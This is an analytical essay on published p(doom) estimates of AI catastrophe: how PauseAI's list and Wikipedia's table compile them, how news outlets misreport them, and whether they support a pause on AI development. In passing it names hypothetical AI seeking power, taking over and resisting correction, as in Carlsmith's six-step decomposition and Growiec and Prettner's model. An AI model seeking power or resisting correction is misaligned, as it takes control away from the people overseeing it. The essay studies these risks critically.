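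The two pieces disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept Alexander's case for giving probabilities to unique events, but object to governments restricting people's freedom based on numbers nobody can justify. However, unreliable forecasts can be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and one of their readers asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Their essay has no good answer to this. They set aside possible reasons for underestimation because they think people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof, but that is a political view and doesn't affect how large the risk is.

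The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported, from a late 2025 survey, that benchmark results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. This is a reason not to treat the superforecasters' low p(doom) estimate as the sensible default, although underestimating AI progress isn't the same as underestimating the risk of extinction.

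### Questions with the blanks filled in

AI Impacts gives each estimate a year and a description of the event, which makes some comparisons possible. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, estimated the chance that advanced AI that plans and acts strategically would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split this into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones happen: such AI becomes feasible (65%), people have strong incentives to build it (80%), safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (40%), some deployed systems seek power in very damaging ways (65%), this grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%), and that amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

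0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Nate Soares of MIRI gave 77% for the same event by the same date, so the gap between his figure and Carlsmith's 5% is a real disagreement. To reach 77% through six steps, Soares would need to average about 96% on each, and a reader can ask which steps the two disagree on. The table also shows that Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% a year later.

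Unlike PauseAI's list, Wikipedia's table has a date column, but the dates need checking. The table dates the 5–50% estimate from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025. Legg gave that estimate in 2011, and May 2025 is when a Wikipedia editor looked up the source page.

Researchers can also set the conditions for an estimate themselves. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, with a five-year horizon for the most severe harms. They gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome even if the world adopts pragmatic safety measures. Those five included environmental harm and unemployment, so "catastrophic" here again covers outcomes far less severe than extinction.

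The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which Harford described in October 2026, defines the event most precisely. AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of specific sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The smaller losses are common enough to observe, so people can check those forecasts and perhaps learn something about the larger ones. But PauseAI says people most often use p(doom) to mean an AI takeover, and a takeover in which nobody dies might never show up in a count of lives and money.

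## How the list is used in public debate

Many people find the figures from PauseAI's list in a news story or a Wikipedia table. They may never see PauseAI's warnings that definitions vary and time horizons are often missing.

### Roman Yampolskiy's eight nines

On March 12, 2024, Yampolskiy posted "I am at 99.999999%" on X, with a link to PauseAI's list. He directs a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville and thinks advanced AI will be nearly impossible to control. "I am at" sounds like he was placing himself on a scale. He was not in preview 109 of the list but was in preview 150, so he was probably reacting to the list, and the editors then added him.

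Yampolskiy's March figure of 99.999999% leaves humanity a one in 100 million chance of avoiding doom. In June, Business Insider's *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance* (2024) gave 99.9%, which leaves one in 1,000. In September 2026, Scribner gave 99.99%, or one in 10,000. Any of the three would put him at the top of PauseAI's list, because they differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But going from 99.9% to 99.999999% multiplies the odds by about 100,000, which would take evidence as strong as that needed to go from 50% to 99.999%. Yampolskiy is unlikely to have lost that much confidence between March and June, and he probably meant each time that he was almost certain.

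Wikipedia's editors list him at 99.9%–99.999999%, citing the March post and the June article. The editors made this range from two separate statements, although it looks like one person's range of uncertainty.

The figure also makes little sense as an overall probability of doom. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT downplays AI's threat to humanity*, Yampolskiy thinks the only way to avoid doom is not to build such AI. If 99.999999% accounted for the chance that nobody builds it, he would be giving humanity less than a one in 100 million chance of stopping, and his advice to stop would be almost pointless. He more likely meant the probability of doom if somebody builds superintelligence.

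It's also unclear what he counts as doom. Business Insider reports that he predicts three kinds of bad outcome: everyone dies, everyone suffers and wishes they were dead, or people lose their purpose because AI can do every job. The headlines said that AI would wipe us out, although nobody dies in the third outcome.

### From the list to the news

In April 2024, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gave the 99.999999% estimate directly under its headline. Its author, Wayne Williams, ended by sending readers to "the list here" for other people's estimates. That list is almost certainly PauseAI's, because the article matches it in several ways. Williams defined p(doom) much as PauseAI does, with the same examples of a biological weapon and a nuclear war. He called Geoffrey Hinton "Geoff", as PauseAI does, and "one of the other three godfathers of AI", which looks like a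 garbled version of PauseAI's description. He also gave Hinton's estimate as a 10% chance that AI wipes us out in the next 20 years, a period that appears only in previews 150 and 158 among the known copies of PauseAI's list.

Williams left out PauseAI's warnings. He wrote that Yoshua Bengio "raises the figure to 20%", as if Bengio and Hinton had answered the same question, though he gave a deadline only for Hinton's figure.

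He also wrote that nobody else came close to Yann LeCun's optimism. This was true of the people on the list that spring, when the next-lowest entries were Vitalik Buterin's and Hinton's, but not of everyone who had given an estimate. Marc Andreessen's 0%, which Wikipedia's editors trace to a March 2024 New Yorker article, was already in print. The superforecasters had given their median of 0.38% in 2022, but PauseAI didn't list them until preview 180.

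Williams's article is also Wikipedia's source for LeCun's estimate. Williams doesn't quote LeCun and seems to have taken the number from a campaign group's list, so the citation makes the figure look better supported than it is.

Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?* embedded a copy of a list, posted on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT under the same title as PauseAI's page, "List of P(doom) values". If the post was a screenshot, readers could not click the percentages to check the sources. Kevin Okemwa, who wrote the article, said it was clear from the list that every major player in AI had a different p(doom). But no known version of PauseAI's list includes Sam Altman of OpenAI or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Wright quotes Altman as saying he has "never known how to put an exact number on p(doom)".

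Okemwa also called p(doom) an equation for calculating the probability that AI will end humanity. This is a worse error than leaving out a warning, because it suggests that the people on the list used a shared method to calculate their figures. Under a subheading about "inevitable doom", he reported Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of 70%, though that leaves a 30% chance of avoiding doom. An earlier Windows Central story had used Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.999999%, but this one used his estimate of 99.9% without mentioning the change.

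### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within an hour and a half, Evan Hubinger posted that he agreed and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within ten years. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger's post had about 40 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it two days later, and Axios reported that Coxon's had over 110 million.

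Hubinger's estimate is unusually clear because it is for a specific event (AI kills all humans) by a specific deadline. Wright reports that Hubinger had previously put the "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%, and mentions no deadline. The two estimates are compatible, since the higher one can include later disasters and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Hubinger was not on PauseAI's list in May 2026. If the editors added him, the extinction estimate would put him near Buterin, towards the bottom, and the 80% estimate would put him near Dan Hendrycks, towards the top.

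Scribner's explainer for Axios appeared the day after the posts. He wrote that the chances "depend on who you ask", with the word "depend" linked to PauseAI's list. Scribner kept more of the caveats than TechRadar or Windows Central. He wrote that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. But he then gave several people's figures together without giving time horizons or saying which kind of doom each person meant.

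Other readers went to Wikipedia. The programmer Armin Ronacher wrote on September 12 that he had visited its p(doom) page because of the news and found Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25%. Ronacher took this as the probability of "something bad happening", which is vague but safer than assuming Amodei meant extinction.

### Uses by researchers

Two economists, Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, took nine estimates from PauseAI's page and showed how each could arise from four probabilities. These are the chances that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), and, if they don't, that it later goes wrong and resists correction (p₄):

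p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four probabilities to 50% gives about 19%, which the economists matched with Bengio's 20%. For Amodei's 10–25%, they assumed that transformative AI was certain to arrive, set the chances of takeover and of bad goals at 30% each, and used 50% for the last step. This gives about 20%. Two people can therefore give the same p(doom) even if one doubts that transformative AI will arrive and the other is sure it will.

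Growiec and Prettner warn readers not to attribute the four inputs to the people named, but they are less careful with the estimates. They report LeCun's "less than 0.01%" as "a confident 0%". They give Hinton 50%, although his place on the list fits about 30%. They probably took the higher figure from the note about his "kinda 50-50" view of good outcomes. They also write that p(doom) typically means extinction within the 21st century, which is much narrower than PauseAI's definition.

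These slips don't affect their main result, which doesn't depend on anyone's estimate being right. They ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for all of humanity should accept in return for faster growth. They find that even a low risk justifies spending heavily on safety, and that the planner may prefer not to build transformative AI if the risk can't be eliminated. The second finding depends on a limit to how much wealth can improve people's lives. Suppose life without transformative AI is worth 90 on a scale where 100 is the best possible and extinction is zero. Then a one-off gamble on reaching 100 is worth taking only if the risk of extinction is below 10%. If the scale had no upper limit, a large enough boom could justify almost any risk.

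Globaia's *How It Could Go*, which refers readers to PauseAI and Wikipedia for compiled references, handles the estimates more carefully. Its chart uses a different marker shape for each of four questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. Globaia removed any figure it couldn't trace to the person's own words and puts people who never gave a number in a separate band.

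### PauseAI's argument from any p(doom)

PauseAI ends the page by telling readers that, however high their p(doom) is, they probably agree that "we should not allow AI companies to gamble with our future". It then asks them to join the campaign.

This argument depends on at least three premises. The first is that even a low p(doom) is intolerable when everyone's future is at stake. The second is that companies have no right to impose such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, and the third is that stopping them would lower the risk by enough to outweigh the downsides. If the first premise is true, the argument hardly depends on whether Bengio's figure should be 10% or 40%. Most of the problems with comparing the estimates then don't undermine it, but the ranking also does little to support its conclusion.

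The French group Pause IA makes the appeal slightly stronger, saying that AI companies should "en aucun cas" (under no circumstances) be allowed to play with our future. It also changes the warning about comparing estimates. PauseAI says comparison is difficult because people often don't specify a time horizon, while Pause IA says the reason is that people disagree about when a catastrophe is likely. A French reader could easily conclude that everyone on the list had given a date.

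Safety standards for other technologies partly support the first premise. Globaia compares the forecasts with the yearly risk of failure that society tolerates for one existing dam, 1 in 10,000. The AI experts' median of 3% by 2100 works out at about 1 in 2,500 a year, four times that limit. The superforecasters' estimate is about half the limit, but extinction would kill far more people than a dam failure. PauseAI's supporters similarly say that no other industry could impose a 1% chance of killing the public.

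The premise is weakest for the lowest estimates on the list. A 0.01% risk of extinction amounts to about 800,000 expected deaths among people alive today. If AI would soon save a million of them a year through better medicine, a one-year pause would lead to more deaths among them than it prevented, even if it removed the risk completely. Counting future generations could reverse this result, but then the argument depends on how much we owe to people who don't yet exist, and many readers with a low p(doom) won't agree about that.

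Some people with much higher estimates also reject the conclusion. Elon Musk, who is on the list, put the risk at 10% or 20% and said in the same talk that the probable good outcome outweighed the bad one. *The people arguing against stopping (or pausing)*, a post in favor of stopping, argues that opponents either expect superhuman AI to be far off or have a low p(doom). If so, a person's p(doom) affects whether they support a pause, and PauseAI can't assume everyone will agree.

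The third premise is the hardest to defend. If the risk is 20% without a pause and still 20% after one, the pause has achieved nothing, however frightening 20% is. Critics worry that development would continue in secret or move to countries that refuse to take part. Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator* puts numbers on this worry. In its pause scenario, twelve secret labs each have a 38% chance of causing doom, and all of them must succeed in making their AI safe:

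1 − 0.62¹² ≈ 99.7%

For the scenario without a pause, the calculator lowers the risk to 8% per lab and assumes that only one open lab has to succeed. These assumptions produce most of the difference. The second is doubtful, because one lab's success would not undo the harm if another had already released a dangerous system. The worry about secrecy is still reasonable. Growiec and Prettner, who favor much more work on safety, also note that coordination within the United States would fail if China and others did not cooperate.

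PauseAI responds by proposing an international agreement with an agency to enforce it, so the objection applies mainly to a pause by one country or a few companies. Whether inspectors could find a secret training run is a technical question, and p(doom) estimates are not evidence about it.

Critics also point to the harm a false alarm could do. If the risk is 1%, there is a 99% chance that no catastrophe comes, and people may then remember the campaigners as having been wrong and ignore later warnings. Supporters reply that they would gladly accept the embarrassment, and that the campaign might be the reason no catastrophe came. The second reply may be true, but it would be hard to check, since a successful pause and an unnecessary one could look the same.

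Supporters of a pause also treat pausing as the baseline, and ask anyone with another plan to show that it would do better. Some add that governments should build the means to pause now, even if they don't use them yet. This preparation is easier to justify at a low p(doom) than an immediate halt, because it requires giving up much less. But PauseAI is asking for development to stop now, and a reader whose p(doom) is 1% could support the preparation and still reject the halt.
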